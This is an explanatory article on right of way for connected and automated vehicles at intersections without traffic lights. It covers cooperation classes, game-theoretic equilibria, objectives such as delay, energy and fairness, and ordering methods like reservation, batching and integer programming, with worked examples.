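# How connected and automated vehicles share right of way at unsignalised intersections, and how cooperation levels are assigned for the system optimum

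## The decision to be made at an intersection without traffic lights

A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) drives itself and exchanges data by radio with other vehicles or with roadside equipment. At an unsignalised intersection, which has no traffic lights, human drivers work out who crosses first from signs, from rules such as priority to the right, and from watching one another. CAVs can decide the order by exchanging messages before any of them arrives. A vehicle that does not need to stop then keeps moving, and vehicles whose paths do not meet can cross at the same time.

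Proposals for deciding right of way without traffic lights differ in who makes the decision and what they try to achieve. One group assigns each vehicle or stream of traffic a cooperation level, a number that determines how much it gives way. Waiting times depend on how these levels are assigned, so the designer has to search for a good assignment.

Intersections matter for safety as well as for waiting time. According to *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), 5.46 million of the 10.91 million vehicles in police-reported US crashes that year, or 50%, crashed at an intersection or in traffic related to one. Among vehicles in fatal crashes, the share was 30%. The share of crashes, rather than vehicles, is probably a little lower, since a car that runs off an open road alone adds only one vehicle to the total.

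In *About Intersection Safety*, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) reports that 12,036 of the 42,514 road deaths in 2022 occurred at intersections or driveways, 4,204 of them at intersections with signals. Roughly two thirds happened where there was no signal, though unsignalised intersections are also the most common type. These counts do not show how many of the crashes coordinated vehicles would avoid.

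### Streams and conflict points

In a simple example, two roads cross at right angles and traffic keeps to the right. Vehicles enter from four approaches, and from each they can turn left, go straight on or turn right. All vehicles that enter from the same approach and make the same movement form a traffic stream, so there are twelve streams.

Qin, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management*, count 32 points where the paths of motor vehicles cross, merge or diverge. Sixteen are crossings, of which twelve involve left turns and four involve only straight-on streams from adjacent approaches. Eight are merges, two in each exit road, where three streams join. At the remaining eight, where a path divides, vehicles that came in one behind the other risk a rear-end or sideswipe collision but have no right of way to settle. That leaves 24 conflict points relevant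 to right of way, where the paths of two streams cross or merge. Pedestrians and cyclists add 24 more where they meet motor traffic.

A vehicle has length and width, so planners draw a conflict area around each conflict point and admit one vehicle at a time. Akbari and Thunberg (2025), in *Two-dimensional Decompositions of High-dimensional Configurations*, also assume that each vehicle follows a fixed path. They acknowledge studies in which real vehicles strayed from their lanes inside intersections, but the assumption greatly simplifies the task because planners then only have to decide the timing.

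### Order, time and speed

Timing covers which vehicle goes first, when each vehicle enters the conflict area, and the speed profile it follows to get there. Suppose two CAVs are on crossing paths, A from the south and B from the east, each 60 m from the conflict area and travelling at 12 m/s, so that both would arrive after 5 s. If A goes first and takes 1 s to clear the area, it occupies the area from 5 s to 6 s. If the designer requires a safety gap of at least 2 s between one vehicle leaving the area and the next entering, B may enter from 8 s. B can keep its speed, then brake late and wait at the edge, or it can slow down at once and enter at 8 s without stopping. Slowing down early generally uses less energy, and B also clears the area sooner because it is already moving when it enters.

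Akbari and Thunberg represent the problem as a map. One axis shows A's distance along its path and the other shows B's, so each point gives the positions of both vehicles, and a crossing is a line from one corner of the map to the opposite corner. The conflict area is a rectangle that the line must not enter. Which vehicle goes first depends on which side of the rectangle the line passes. The slope of the line at any point is the ratio of the two speeds. The passing order is a different kind of choice from the speeds. No series of small, safe adjustments can change the order, because at some stage the line would have to cut through the rectangle.

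Vehicles can coordinate at an intersection only if they know about each other early enough. FHWA's *Cooperative Driving Automation Transportation Systems Management and Operations Strategies and Use Cases* sets out a sequence for intersections with stop signs. A vehicle starts transmitting its position, speed, intended movement and a few points of its future path when it enters the communication area. Roadside software processes these messages and broadcasts when vehicles should act. Each vehicle then plans its own speed profile and keeps control of collision avoidance. This split goes back to FHWA's *Cooperative Automation Research* (2021), which put one component on the roadside equipment and another on the vehicles.

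### Measures of a good crossing

Delay is the extra time a vehicle takes compared with crossing unhindered. In the example, A has no delay, while B is delayed by at least 3 s, and by more if it must regain speed afterwards. Throughput is the number of vehicles that leave the intersection in a given time, usually an hour. It distinguishes good schemes from bad ones only in heavy traffic. If 300 vehicles arrive per hour and every scheme can handle 600, throughput is 300 per hour under all of them, so the schemes have to be compared by delay.

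Researchers often assess safety by post-encroachment time (PET), the measured time between one vehicle leaving a conflict area and the next entering it. If B enters at 7.4 s instead of 8 s, the PET is 1.4 s and B has broken the 2 s safety gap. Time to collision (TTC) is the time left until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. A car closing at 5 m/s on another car 20 m ahead has a TTC of 4 s. Two vehicles that would miss each other by half a second at their present speeds have an infinite TTC, because they are not on a collision course, but their PET will be only 0.5 s. Good TTC values alone are therefore weak evidence that a scheme keeps vehicles well apart.

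Penetration rate is the share of vehicles in traffic that are CAVs. The others are human-driven vehicles (HDVs), whose next action the CAVs can predict but not control. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety* (2026) reports simulations with 20 vehicles on the road, 6 of them CAVs, a penetration rate of 30%. If the vehicles mix at random, only about 8% of the possible pairs consist of two CAVs. The other 92% include at least one HDV, which cannot join an agreement.

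### Who makes the decision

A roadside coordinator can receive all the messages, compute one crossing order for every vehicle and send out the times. The plan is consistent because it has a single source, but every vehicle depends on equipment that somebody must install and maintain. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections (2025)* trains a coordinator of this kind and reports a high success rate in simulations with no more than three controlled vehicles.

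The vehicles can also decide by agreement. They exchange proposals until all accept one, or they all run the same calculation on the same data and get the same crossing order. This requires no roadside computer, but a lost message can leave two vehicles with different crossing orders. In FHWA's design, the program that computes the times can run on the roadside or in the vehicle, depending on how the vehicles cooperate.

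Finally, each vehicle can predict what the others will do and act on the prediction. This is the only option a CAV has when it meets an HDV. The difficulty is that what vehicle A should do depends on what vehicle B will do, which in turn depends on what B expects A to do. Level-k reasoning is one way to avoid this circular dependence, because it limits the driver model to a fixed number of steps of reasoning about the other vehicle.

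A single intersection may need more than one of these arrangements. In *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (2025), CAVs can temporarily depart from the fixed right-of-way rules through a joint manoeuvre. HDVs share the same roads, and the planner predicts their motion. According to the paper, most research on automated intersections assumes that all traffic is connected and automated.

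Physical trials have been modest in scale. *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026) used scaled cars to demonstrate crossing without stops. FHWA ran real vehicles on closed tracks, in cases such as two vehicles travelling in conflicting directions.

### Classes of communication and levels of cooperation

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, defines four classes of cooperation between road users in its standard J3216. The short phrases in the table come from the FHWA.

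| Class | Name | In plain words | Example with vehicles A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Status sharing | "Here I am and what I see" | B sends its position and speed |
| B | Intent sharing | "This is what I plan to do" | B adds that it plans to enter at 8 s |
| C | Agreement seeking | "Let's do this together" | A and B exchange proposals and accept an order |
| D | Prescriptive | "I will do as directed" | A roadside unit instructs B to enter at 8 s, and B complies |

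Class A requires very little of a vehicle. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy, notes that even a conventional car driven by a person can share its status if it carries a suitable device.

The classes seem to affect traffic flow. FHWA's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) at Stop-Controlled Intersections* reports simulations of a four-way stop, with demand rising in steps from 600 to 1,800 (the brief states no unit). Traffic broke down at 1,200 with status sharing alone and at 1,800 with intent sharing, but was still stable at 1,800 under prescriptive control (Class D). Intent sharing brought the largest improvement, which suggests that much of the waiting at a stop sign comes from not knowing what the other vehicles are about to do. FHWA attributes the further gain under Class D to a better departure order, so that part comes from how the order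 is decided rather than from the radio link. The brief leaves mixed traffic, with only some vehicles equipped, to future work.

The current edition of SAE J3216, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), classifies machine-to-machine communication, and one manoeuvre can involve several classes at once. For instance, SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge under Class D control in which the merging vehicles also send Class A or Class C messages.

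FHWA's annual report for 2022 describes Classes A to D as "increasing levels of cooperation", but from here on, a cooperation level means any number, whether a rank or a weight, that is assigned to a stream or vehicle and fixes how far it gives way. The class alone does not determine who yields, because two vehicles may both accept Class D instructions and still have different cooperation levels, one high enough to go first and the other not.

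### A game between two vehicles

The smallest possible case shows why such a number is useful. Game theory describes a situation by its players, their available strategies and the payoff each player receives from every combination of strategies. Suppose A and B again arrive together, and each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to go or to yield. The table gives invented losses in arbitrary units, with A's loss first. Each vehicle loses 100 in a collision, 3 if it waits while the other crosses, and 5 if both wait, because they have lost time and still have to settle who goes first.

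| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 100, 100 | 0, 3 |
| **A yields** | 3, 0 | 5, 5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one per vehicle, in which no vehicle can lower its cost by changing only its own action. "A goes, B yields" is an equilibrium because yielding would raise A's cost from 0 to 5, and going would raise B's from 3 to 100. By symmetry, "B goes, A yields" is another. Both are safe and quick, but A and B cannot tell from the game which one to play.

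There is a third equilibrium, in which each vehicle chooses at random. Let *p* be the probability that the other vehicle goes. Going then costs 100*p* on average, and yielding costs 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*). A vehicle will randomise only if the two are equal:

100*p* = 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*), so *p* = 5/102, or about 4.9%.

Both vehicles then wait with probability (97/102)², about 90% of the time, and collide with probability (5/102)², about 0.24% of the time. Exactly one vehicle goes, the desired outcome, in only about 9% of encounters. The average cost per vehicle in this equilibrium is 4.9, which is worse than the cost of 3 for a vehicle that always gives way under a fixed rule.

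Raising the collision cost does not solve the problem. At a cost of 10,000, the probability that each vehicle goes falls to about 0.05%, and both wait 99.9% of the time. Real vehicles can look again a moment later, so a single blind choice exaggerates their difficulty. But if both wait, they face the same decision again. With the original costs, repeating the same random draw until at least one vehicle moved would take about ten rounds on average, and 2.5% of encounters would end in a collision.

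Vehicles that reach the intersection together therefore need a way to decide which goes first. Priority to the right works for two vehicles at right angles, but not when four arrive together, because each has another on its right. Reservation systems, which grant crossing times on request, commonly use the order of arrival. A cooperation level can also settle the order if it is used as a rank. If vehicle A has rank 2, vehicle B has rank 1, and the higher rank goes first, then A goes and B yields. This is an equilibrium, so once both know the ranks, neither can do better by changing its action alone. The method fails if the ranks are equal, or if A and B hold different values for them. A cooperation level used as a weight works less directly, by making one vehicle's losses, such as delay, count for more when a planner compares the two orders.

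With two identical vehicles, the total cost is 3 whichever goes first, so any tie-breaking rule works. If B is instead a full bus whose waiting costs 30, the two safe equilibria stay the same, but the total cost is 30 if A goes first and 3 if the bus does. The system optimum, the joint choice with the best total result, therefore always puts the bus first. Whether that is fair to A depends on the intersection's other goals.

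## Choosing what the intersection should optimise

Before looking for the system optimum, the designer has to decide what to optimise. Common choices are total delay, throughput, energy use, the longest delay to any one vehicle, and delay weighted by the number of passengers. In light traffic the choice hardly matters, because most vehicles cross without conflict. When several vehicles need the same conflict area at about the same time, different objectives can lead to different passing orders.

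### One vehicle and a stream of four

Suppose vehicle B would reach the conflict area at 0 s on one road, and A1, A2, A3 and A4 would reach it at 0.5, 2.0, 3.5 and 5.0 s on the crossing road. Consecutive vehicles must enter at least 1.5 s apart if they come from the same road, and at least 3 s apart if they come from different roads. The A vehicles cannot overtake one another, so the planner only has to choose B's place in the order.

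If B goes first, it enters at 0 s, and A1, A2, A3 and A4 enter at 3, 4.5, 6.0 and 7.5 s. Those four are each 2.5 s late, for a total delay of 10 s. If B goes second, A1 crosses on time, B enters at 3.5 s, and A2, A3 and A4 enter at 6.5, 8.0 and 9.5 s. B is then 3.5 s late and the last three are each 4.5 s late, for a total of 17 s.

| Place of B | Delay of B (s) | Delays of A1 to A4 (s) | Total delay (s) | Longest delay (s) | Last vehicle enters at (s) |
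|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 17 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Third | 5 | 0, 0, 4.5, 4.5 | 14 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Fourth | 6.5 | 0, 0, 0, 4.5 | 11 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Last | 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Putting B last gives the lowest total delay, 8 s, but B bears all of it. Putting B first raises the total to 10 s, but no vehicle waits more than 2.5 s. Putting B in the middle gives a higher total delay than either, because every A vehicle behind B has to wait for two changes of stream. This also makes the best order hard to find in small steps. If a planner starts with B first and moves it back one place, the total rises from 10 to 17 s, and B has to move back three more places before the total falls below 10 s.

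Maximising throughput leads to a different answer, because throughput for a fixed group of vehicles is highest when the last one gets through soonest. *Conflict-free Cooperation Method for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2021) uses this kind of objective, the time needed to clear all the vehicles. Under this objective, B should go first in the example, since the last vehicle then enters at 7.5 s instead of 8 s. Researchers call both low delay and quick clearance "efficiency", but the two conflict here.

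### Energy and passengers

The best order for energy depends on how researchers measure it. Xu, Cassandras and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Cooperative Driving Strategies for CAVs at Signal-Free Intersections*, add up squared acceleration over time. Ghori, Adil and colleagues (2025), in *Intervention Strategies for Fairness and Efficiency at Autonomous Single-Intersection Traffic Flows*, add up changes of speed. Suppose all five vehicles cruise at *v* = 12 m/s, adjust their speed over the last 250 m, and enter at 12 m/s again. That stretch normally takes *T* = 20.8 s. For a vehicle that must arrive *D* seconds late, the smallest possible value of the squared-acceleration measure is

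12(*vD*)² / (*T* + *D*)³.

With B first, the four A vehicles need 3.4 m²/s³ between them, the lowest figure for any of the five orders. With B last, B alone needs 4.6. But changes of speed add up to at least 10.3 m/s with B first and only 6.7 m/s with B last, so that measure favours putting B last. The results differ because squaring makes one large correction count for more than several small ones, and that order requires one large correction. Neither measure is fuel consumption, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is an approximation.

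In their simulations of a four-way intersection with one lane per approach, different strategies also gave the lowest delay and the lowest energy value. At 360 vehicles per hour and lane, a search through many possible crossing orders gave an average delay of 3.25 s and an energy value of 0.64. Inserting each new vehicle at the best place in the existing order gave 3.42 s and 0.36, which is 5% more delay but 44% less energy. First come, first served was worse on both measures, at 4.41 s and 0.70, because vehicles had to brake and accelerate more often. Improving a poor order therefore reduces both delay and energy use, but once the order is good, reducing delay further can use more energy.

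Counting people instead of vehicles changes the example again. If B carries two people and each A vehicle carries one, the total delay is 16 person-seconds when B goes last and 10 when it goes first. Most of the practical experience with this objective comes from traffic signals. *HumanLight* (2023) describes earlier signal controllers that minimise total passenger delay and give buses priority according to how full they are. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) covers a method that multiplies the usual weight, derived from queue lengths, by the average number of people per waiting vehicle. The controller can still hold the queue back when the road ahead is congested, so a full bus does not get a green light into a blocked road.

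Bus fleets increasingly collect passenger counts automatically, but a private car would have to report its own. Qin and colleagues point out that the value of time also varies with the trip, for instance between catching a flight and going shopping. Only the traveller knows how urgent the trip is, and a traveller who wants to go first has a reason to exaggerate.

### What vehicles would choose for themselves

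If each vehicle pursues only its own interest, the outcome need not be the system optimum. In the five-vehicle example, all five orders are Nash equilibria. Once the other four entry times are fixed, each vehicle is already entering at its earliest safe moment, so it cannot gain by changing its own time. Equilibrium alone therefore allows any total from 8 to 17 s. (For some games there is a proof that no equilibrium is worse than the optimum by more than a factor of two, under conditions that belong with potential games.)

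Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Competitive and cooperative behaviour analysis of connected and autonomous vehicles*, compare the two kinds of choice for two CAVs on crossing paths. In their Nash game each vehicle picks from a finite list of actions to suit itself, and in their cooperative game the vehicles choose jointly. They report three results:

- The Nash game always has an equilibrium in which neither vehicle chooses at random. A pair of actions is such an equilibrium if and only if at least one vehicle is playing its dominant strategy, the action that is best for it whatever the other does.
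- There may be more than two of these equilibria, but each vehicle receives at most two different payoffs across all of them.
- The best joint choice in the cooperative game is always one of the equilibria.

The third result is encouraging for a planner because neither vehicle then has a reason to depart from the optimal plan on its own. Wang and colleagues also use the results to speed up their search for a solution and extend the method to three or more vehicles. But the results depend on the payoffs in their model. In the earlier go-or-yield game between A and B, neither vehicle has a dominant strategy, but "A goes, B yields" is still an equilibrium. An optimal equilibrium can also be unfair. Sending B last minimises total delay and is an equilibrium, but B still waits 8 s.

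Self-interest causes more trouble when the intersection manager relies on what vehicles report. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) studies two vehicles that each tell a manager when they want to cross. The manager serves the earlier reported time first. Each vehicle wants to cross as close as possible to its preferred time, and being too early is as bad for it as being too late. If the preferred times are 0 s and 1 s, the crossings must be 3 s apart, and both vehicles tell the truth, the first crosses on time and the second about 2 s late. The second can do better by reporting an earlier time than the first, which gives the first a reason to report an even earlier one. The paper shows that such games generally have several equilibria. In some of them, the vehicle that wanted to cross later goes first because the other cannot physically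 arrive as early.

The social objective is the sum of the two vehicles' costs, each of which rises more than proportionally with the deviation from the preferred crossing time, as a square does. The best solution therefore splits the deviation equally, so the vehicles cross at −1 s and 2 s, each 1 s from its preferred time. In this design, a procedure makes the strategic reports on the vehicles' behalf, so that each vehicle does best by reporting truthfully to it. Other designs use bids or credits for the same purpose. Squaring the delays would also change the five-vehicle example, where the squares would sum to 25 if B crosses first and 64 if B crosses last.

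A larger conflict arises before anyone reaches an intersection. Chremos, Beaver and Malikopoulos (2019), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Social Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, model the decision whether to travel by CAV at all. Each of *n* travellers receives a benefit *c* from the trip and an extra benefit *d* from making it by CAV. Every CAV trip also imposes a cost of *d* + 1, which all travellers share equally. Choosing a CAV therefore changes a traveller's own payoff by

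*d* − (*d* + 1)/*n*,

which is positive under the paper's assumptions, whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses a CAV, each ends up with *c* − 1, and if nobody does, each has *c*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everyone's best individual choice makes everyone worse off.

Chremos and colleagues consider two ways out of the dilemma. If travellers also care how their payoff compares with other people's, a group that avoids CAVs can be stable, but it has to include at least half of all travellers. Travellers could instead negotiate a binding agreement. With *d* of about 2, the probability that a large enough group agrees is 100% for three travellers, 24% for six and practically zero for ten or more. The model does not show that CAVs will cause this dilemma, because the dilemma is built into the payoffs, where the shared cost is always set 1 higher than the private benefit.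 It does raise the possibility that a scheme that makes car travel quicker will attract more cars, an effect that delay at a single intersection does not capture.

### Measuring fairness

Researchers measure fairness either by how evenly they distribute something among the vehicles or by how closely the vehicles keep to their order of arrival. Jain's index is a common measure of evenness. For *N* vehicles with amounts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ it is

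(Σ*x*ᵢ)² / (*N* Σ*x*ᵢ²).

The index equals 1 if all the amounts are the same and 1/*N* if one of the *N* vehicles has everything. For the delays in the example, it is 0.80 with B first, 0.79 with B second and 0.20 with B last. The first two values are almost the same, although the total delay is 7 s higher with B second. Making all five vehicles wait 8 s would give an index of 1, so the index is only useful alongside a measure of how long vehicles wait.

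*Fair and Safe* (Shi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the index in a scheme that gives one vehicle at a time permission to follow its planned path. At each time step, a central program scores the vehicles by how long they have waited, how recently they had permission and how much permission they have had so far. It subtracts a penalty for inequality, which is larger for a vehicle that is behind the others than for one that is ahead, and adds a bonus based on speed. In heavy traffic, Jain's index for the number of time steps with permission was about 0.95, compared with 0.84 for an all-way stop. In the most uneven heavy traffic, throughput was 3,480 vehicles per hour, compared with 1,440 for the all-way stop. There were no collisions, but vehicles came critically close more often.

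The scheme is a large improvement on a stop sign, but it does less for fairness than its name suggests. With the weights that Shi and colleagues give, the inequality penalty can put a lower-scoring vehicle ahead of a higher-scoring one only when the speed bonus also contributes. The waiting term stops growing after ten time steps, at most half a second, so it treats a vehicle that has waited one second the same as one that has waited a minute. The index also measures turns at having permission, not delay.

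Ghori and colleagues measure fairness by comparing the order in which vehicles cross with the order in which they arrive. They simulate two single-lane roads crossing at right angles, with random vehicle arrivals. Once vehicles come within a set distance of the crossing, a central controller plans their movements using mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method that combines continuous quantities such as speed with yes-or-no decisions such as which vehicle goes first. The controller rewards speed and penalises deviations from the target positions and speeds. The fair version also penalises each reversal, where two vehicles from different roads cross in the opposite order to their arrival. In their results, they count every vehicle whose place in the crossing order differs from its place in the arrival order.

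The table gives their results for a control radius of 80 m, at or near the best radius for all three traffic levels.

| Arrivals per second on each road | Total delay without fairness penalty (s) | Total delay with fairness penalty (s) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4 | 77.8 | 4.6% |
| 0.7 | 164.0 | 175.0 | 6.7% |
| 0.9 | 305.0 | 328.5 | 7.7% |

At the highest traffic level, the fairness penalty reduced the number of vehicles out of order from 572 to 261. It also reduced the number of times that vehicles from one road crossed as a group, from 367 to 183. With less grouping, right of way changes from one road to the other more often, and each change takes time, which accounts for the extra delay. The controller could manage with a radius of 40 m without the penalty, but needed about 60 m with it.

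The direction of these results is plausible, but the percentages may not carry over to real roads. The vehicles are modelled as points that may follow one another at 3 m, less than the length of a car. At 0.9 arrivals per second, about 6,500 vehicles would pass in an hour, so a total of 305 s averages only about 0.05 s per vehicle. The count also weights a vehicle that lost a tenth of a second the same as one that lost a minute.

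Even the order of arrival depends on where the designer starts the control zone. Xu and colleagues shortened the zone on one approach from 250 m to 150 m, so its vehicles joined the list later. At 450 vehicles per hour per lane, the average delay under first come, first served rose from 6.3 to 8.5 s. Ranking vehicles by their distance from the crossing instead reduced it to 6.4 s.

### The total or a cap on waiting

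The best argument for minimising total delay is that people cross many intersections. A driver who is equally likely to be any of the five vehicles can expect to wait 1.6 s with B last and 2 s with B first. Over many trips, everyone waits less with B last, even though that order looks unfair on a single occasion. Xu and colleagues also find that reordering benefits all vehicles as long as traffic is not too heavy, so the conflict with fairness arises mainly near capacity.

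The argument fails if the same people are always in B's position, as they may be if they live on a minor road. Qin and colleagues note that most schemes make some vehicles wait for the common good without compensation. According to *Analyzing Traffic Delay at Unmanaged Intersections* (2018), a delay-minimising order reduces average delay compared with first come, first served, but makes some vehicles wait longer. Xu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated an overloaded intersection. Reordering reduced the average travel time from 42.3 to 39.1 s but nearly doubled the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the times vary, from 3.4 to 6.7 s. Reordering tends to hold back one or more lanes while vehicles in the others cross in compatible pairs.

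In the extreme case a minor road starves, meaning that its vehicles never get a turn. Suppose vehicle B is waiting on the minor road while A vehicles keep arriving every 1.5 s on the other, and the planner accounts for the next *m* of them. Letting B in now delays each of them by 4.5 s, or 4.5*m* seconds in total. Holding B until they have passed delays only B, by 1.5*m* seconds. The planner therefore holds B, and it makes the same decision again when the next *m* vehicles approach. If *J* vehicles are waiting on B's road, letting them all through delays the A vehicles by a total of *m*(3 + 1.5*J*) seconds, while holding them causes a total delay of 1.5*mJ* seconds. Holding always causes 3*m* seconds less delay, however long the queue becomes.

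*A Tightly Coupled Bi-Level Coordination Framework for CAVs at Road Intersections* (2023) warns of this problem in schemes that maximise throughput, where the first vehicle on some roads may go unscheduled for a long time. It therefore adds waiting time to the objective, weighting the first vehicle's wait by 1, the second's by 1/2, the third's by 1/3, and so on. *PAIM* (2018), a scheme for vehicles travelling in platoons, weighs total delay against the variance of the delays. In the five-vehicle example, the variance is 1.0 s² with B first and 10.2 s² with B last, so B should go first if the designer would accept more than about 0.22 s of extra total delay for each 1 s² reduction in variance.

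Other designs guarantee every vehicle a turn. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (2024) requires safety as well as liveness, meaning that every vehicle eventually crosses. *Rules of the Road* (2020) achieves liveness on a grid of streets by giving priority to the vehicle that has waited longest. The proof holds only if traffic is sparse enough, because otherwise vehicles on a loop of streets can all block one another. Liveness is a weak guarantee, though, because it still allows a vehicle to wait an hour. A cap on waiting sets an actual limit. In the example, any cap from 2.5 s up to just under 8 s means that B goes first, which adds 2 s to the total delay.

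A cap need not reduce capacity much. If both roads have queues, each switch to B's road and back adds 3 s of crossing time, because two of the intervals between vehicles last 3 s instead of 1.5 s. With one such switch a minute, 38 vehicles cross instead of 40, a loss of 5%. With one every 15 s, the loss is 20%. Strict order of arrival can reduce capacity far more. If vehicles arrive alternately from the two roads, only 20 cross per minute. A cap loses less capacity because several vehicles from the minor road can cross together, whereas the reversal penalty in Ghori and colleagues' study discourages such groups.

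If vehicles keep arriving faster than the intersection can serve them, the queues grow without limit, so no cap on total waiting time can hold. The designer can still cap how long the first vehicle in each queue waits. This guarantees every road a turn but does not limit how long vehicles further back wait.

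## Computing a passing order

Once the designer has chosen an objective, the next task is to find a passing order that serves it while vehicles still have time to adjust. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s covers the last 250 m before an intersection in about 17 s, and the closer it gets, the fewer ways it has to respond to a new instruction other than braking.

The methods below are also the baseline for judging cooperation levels. Assigning levels is worthwhile only if it produces a better passing order than these methods do, or a similar one with less computation, less information or less dependence on roadside equipment.

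### Reservation

A vehicle can book its way through the intersection before it arrives, much as a traveller books a hotel room. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, built a scheme on this idea, and according to *LIDSA* (2026) it has served as the basis for many later ones. A program at the intersection, the manager, divides the area into a grid of tiles and records which vehicle has reserved each tile for each moment. It handles a request in four steps:

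1. The vehicle sends its arrival time and speed, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
2. The manager simulates the crossing in small time steps and notes which tiles the vehicle would occupy at each step, with a margin around the vehicle and a margin in time.
3. If another vehicle has already reserved one of those tiles for the same moment, the simulated crossing fails. The manager makes up to two attempts, the first with the vehicle accelerating inside the intersection and the second at constant speed.
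4. If an attempt succeeds, the manager reserves the tiles and sends the vehicle the speeds it must keep. If both fail, it refuses, and the vehicle slows down and asks again up to half a second later.

Suppose vehicle A has reserved a tile from 5.0 to 5.6 s, including the margin. B's simulated path would occupy the tile from 5.4 s, so the manager rejects B's request. If B then slows down enough to reach the tile at 6.2 s, its next request succeeds. No vehicle may enter without a reservation, so a lost message should cause a delay but not a collision.

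When two vehicles request the same tiles for the same moment, a "first come, first served" policy gives them to the vehicle that asked first. According to *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014), this policy needs minimal information. The manager considers one request at a time and never compares whole passing orders.

In the simplest version, a vehicle further back in a lane could reserve the tiles that the front vehicle needed, and the front vehicle then blocked the whole lane. Under Dresner and Stone's remedy, once a vehicle's request fails, the manager refuses requests from further back in the lane until that vehicle has a reservation. The manager estimates each vehicle's distance from the intersection by multiplying its arrival speed by the time left until it arrives.

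Besides tile-based reservations, *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020) lists schemes that reserve the whole intersection for one vehicle, schemes that reserve single conflict points, and one that plans around the vehicles themselves and lets them use the opposite lanes. Finer tiles usually reduce delay, but with two lanes in each direction, a 3 × 3 grid caused more delay than a 2 × 2 grid because vehicles travelling in opposite directions had to share the middle row. Computation also grows with the square of the number of tiles along each side.

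In simulations with one lane in each direction, even a 2 × 2 grid kept average delay below 0.1 s at a traffic level that overloaded signals with cycles of 10, 30 and 50 s. With three lanes in each direction and a 24 × 24 grid, average delay reached only 0.35 s in heavy traffic. These improvements are very large, but the signals ran on fixed cycles that did not respond to traffic, and the simulator spread traffic over the lanes as evenly as possible, which favours reservations.

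Researchers use "first come, first served" for two rules. Under Dresner and Stone's rule, a vehicle that requests a reservation later can cross earlier if it fits into a gap. The stricter rule requires vehicles to enter in exactly the order they reached the control zone. It is easier to outperform, so an improvement over it is weak evidence of how a method compares with reservation.

### Batching

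Batching lets several vehicles from the same stream cross together, so that right of way changes between roads less often. With the gaps from the five-vehicle example, 1.5 s within a road and 3 s between roads, two queued roads that take turns in batches of *b* vehicles can serve

40*b* / (*b* + 1) vehicles per minute.

That is 20 with single vehicles, 27 with batches of two, 33 with batches of five and 36 with batches of ten. Most of the gain comes from the first few vehicles in a batch, but the time between one road's batches grows steadily, from 6 s with single vehicles to 12 s with batches of five and 19.5 s with batches of ten.

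Batching needs hardly any computing, but a fixed batch size does not suit every situation. In light traffic, waiting for a batch to fill would delay vehicles for no benefit. *Conflict-free Cooperation Method for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* describes batching as better than order of arrival but not as good as the best order.

### How many orders there are

The obvious way to find the best order is to try them all. If vehicles in the same lane cannot overtake, *N* vehicles in four lanes have

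*N*! / (*n*₁! *n*₂! *n*₃! *n*₄!)

possible orders, where *n*₁ to *n*₄ are the numbers in each lane and *N*! is the product of all whole numbers up to *N*. The last column assumes a computer that checks a million orders per second.

| Vehicles in each of four lanes | Total vehicles | Possible orders | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 24 | under 0.001 s |
| 2 | 8 | 2,520 | 0.003 s |
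| 3 | 12 | 369,600 | 0.4 s |
| 4 | 16 | 63,063,000 | 1 minute |
| 5 | 20 | 11,732,745,024 | 3.3 hours |
| 6 | 24 | about 2.3 trillion | 27 days |

Some of these orders are equivalent, because two vehicles whose paths do not meet can cross together whichever is listed first. Even so, the number of orders grows far too fast to check them all in time. In *Optimal Cooperative Driving at Signal-Free Intersections with Polynomial-Time Complexity*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2021) timed a full enumeration on a personal computer. It took 0.018 s for 10 vehicles, 3 s for 14 and nearly 19 minutes for 18. The 18 vehicles would have had to stop long before the calculation finished.

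### Integer programming and tree search

Integer programming avoids checking every order separately. For each pair of vehicles on conflicting paths, the planner introduces a variable *b* that is 1 if A goes first and 0 if B does. With entry times *t*_A and *t*_B, a required gap Δ and a very large number *M*, two conditions describe the choice:

*t*_B − *t*_A + *M*(1 − *b*) ≥ Δ

*t*_A − *t*_B + *Mb* ≥ Δ

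If *b* = 1, the first condition makes B enter at least Δ after A, and *M* is so large that the second always holds. If *b* = 0, the second condition makes A enter at least Δ after B, and the first always holds. Further conditions keep vehicles in the same lane apart and prevent any vehicle from entering before it can reach the intersection.

Four vehicles on each of two crossing roads, all going straight, form 16 conflicting pairs and so 65,536 combinations of zeros and ones. A solver calculates the best result that a group of combinations could achieve, and discards the group if it has already found a better one. This often saves a lot of computation, but in the worst case the computation still grows exponentially with the number of conflicts. The main advantage of this approach is flexibility. For instance, Ghori and colleagues could penalise reversals of the arrival order by adding a term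 to the objective.

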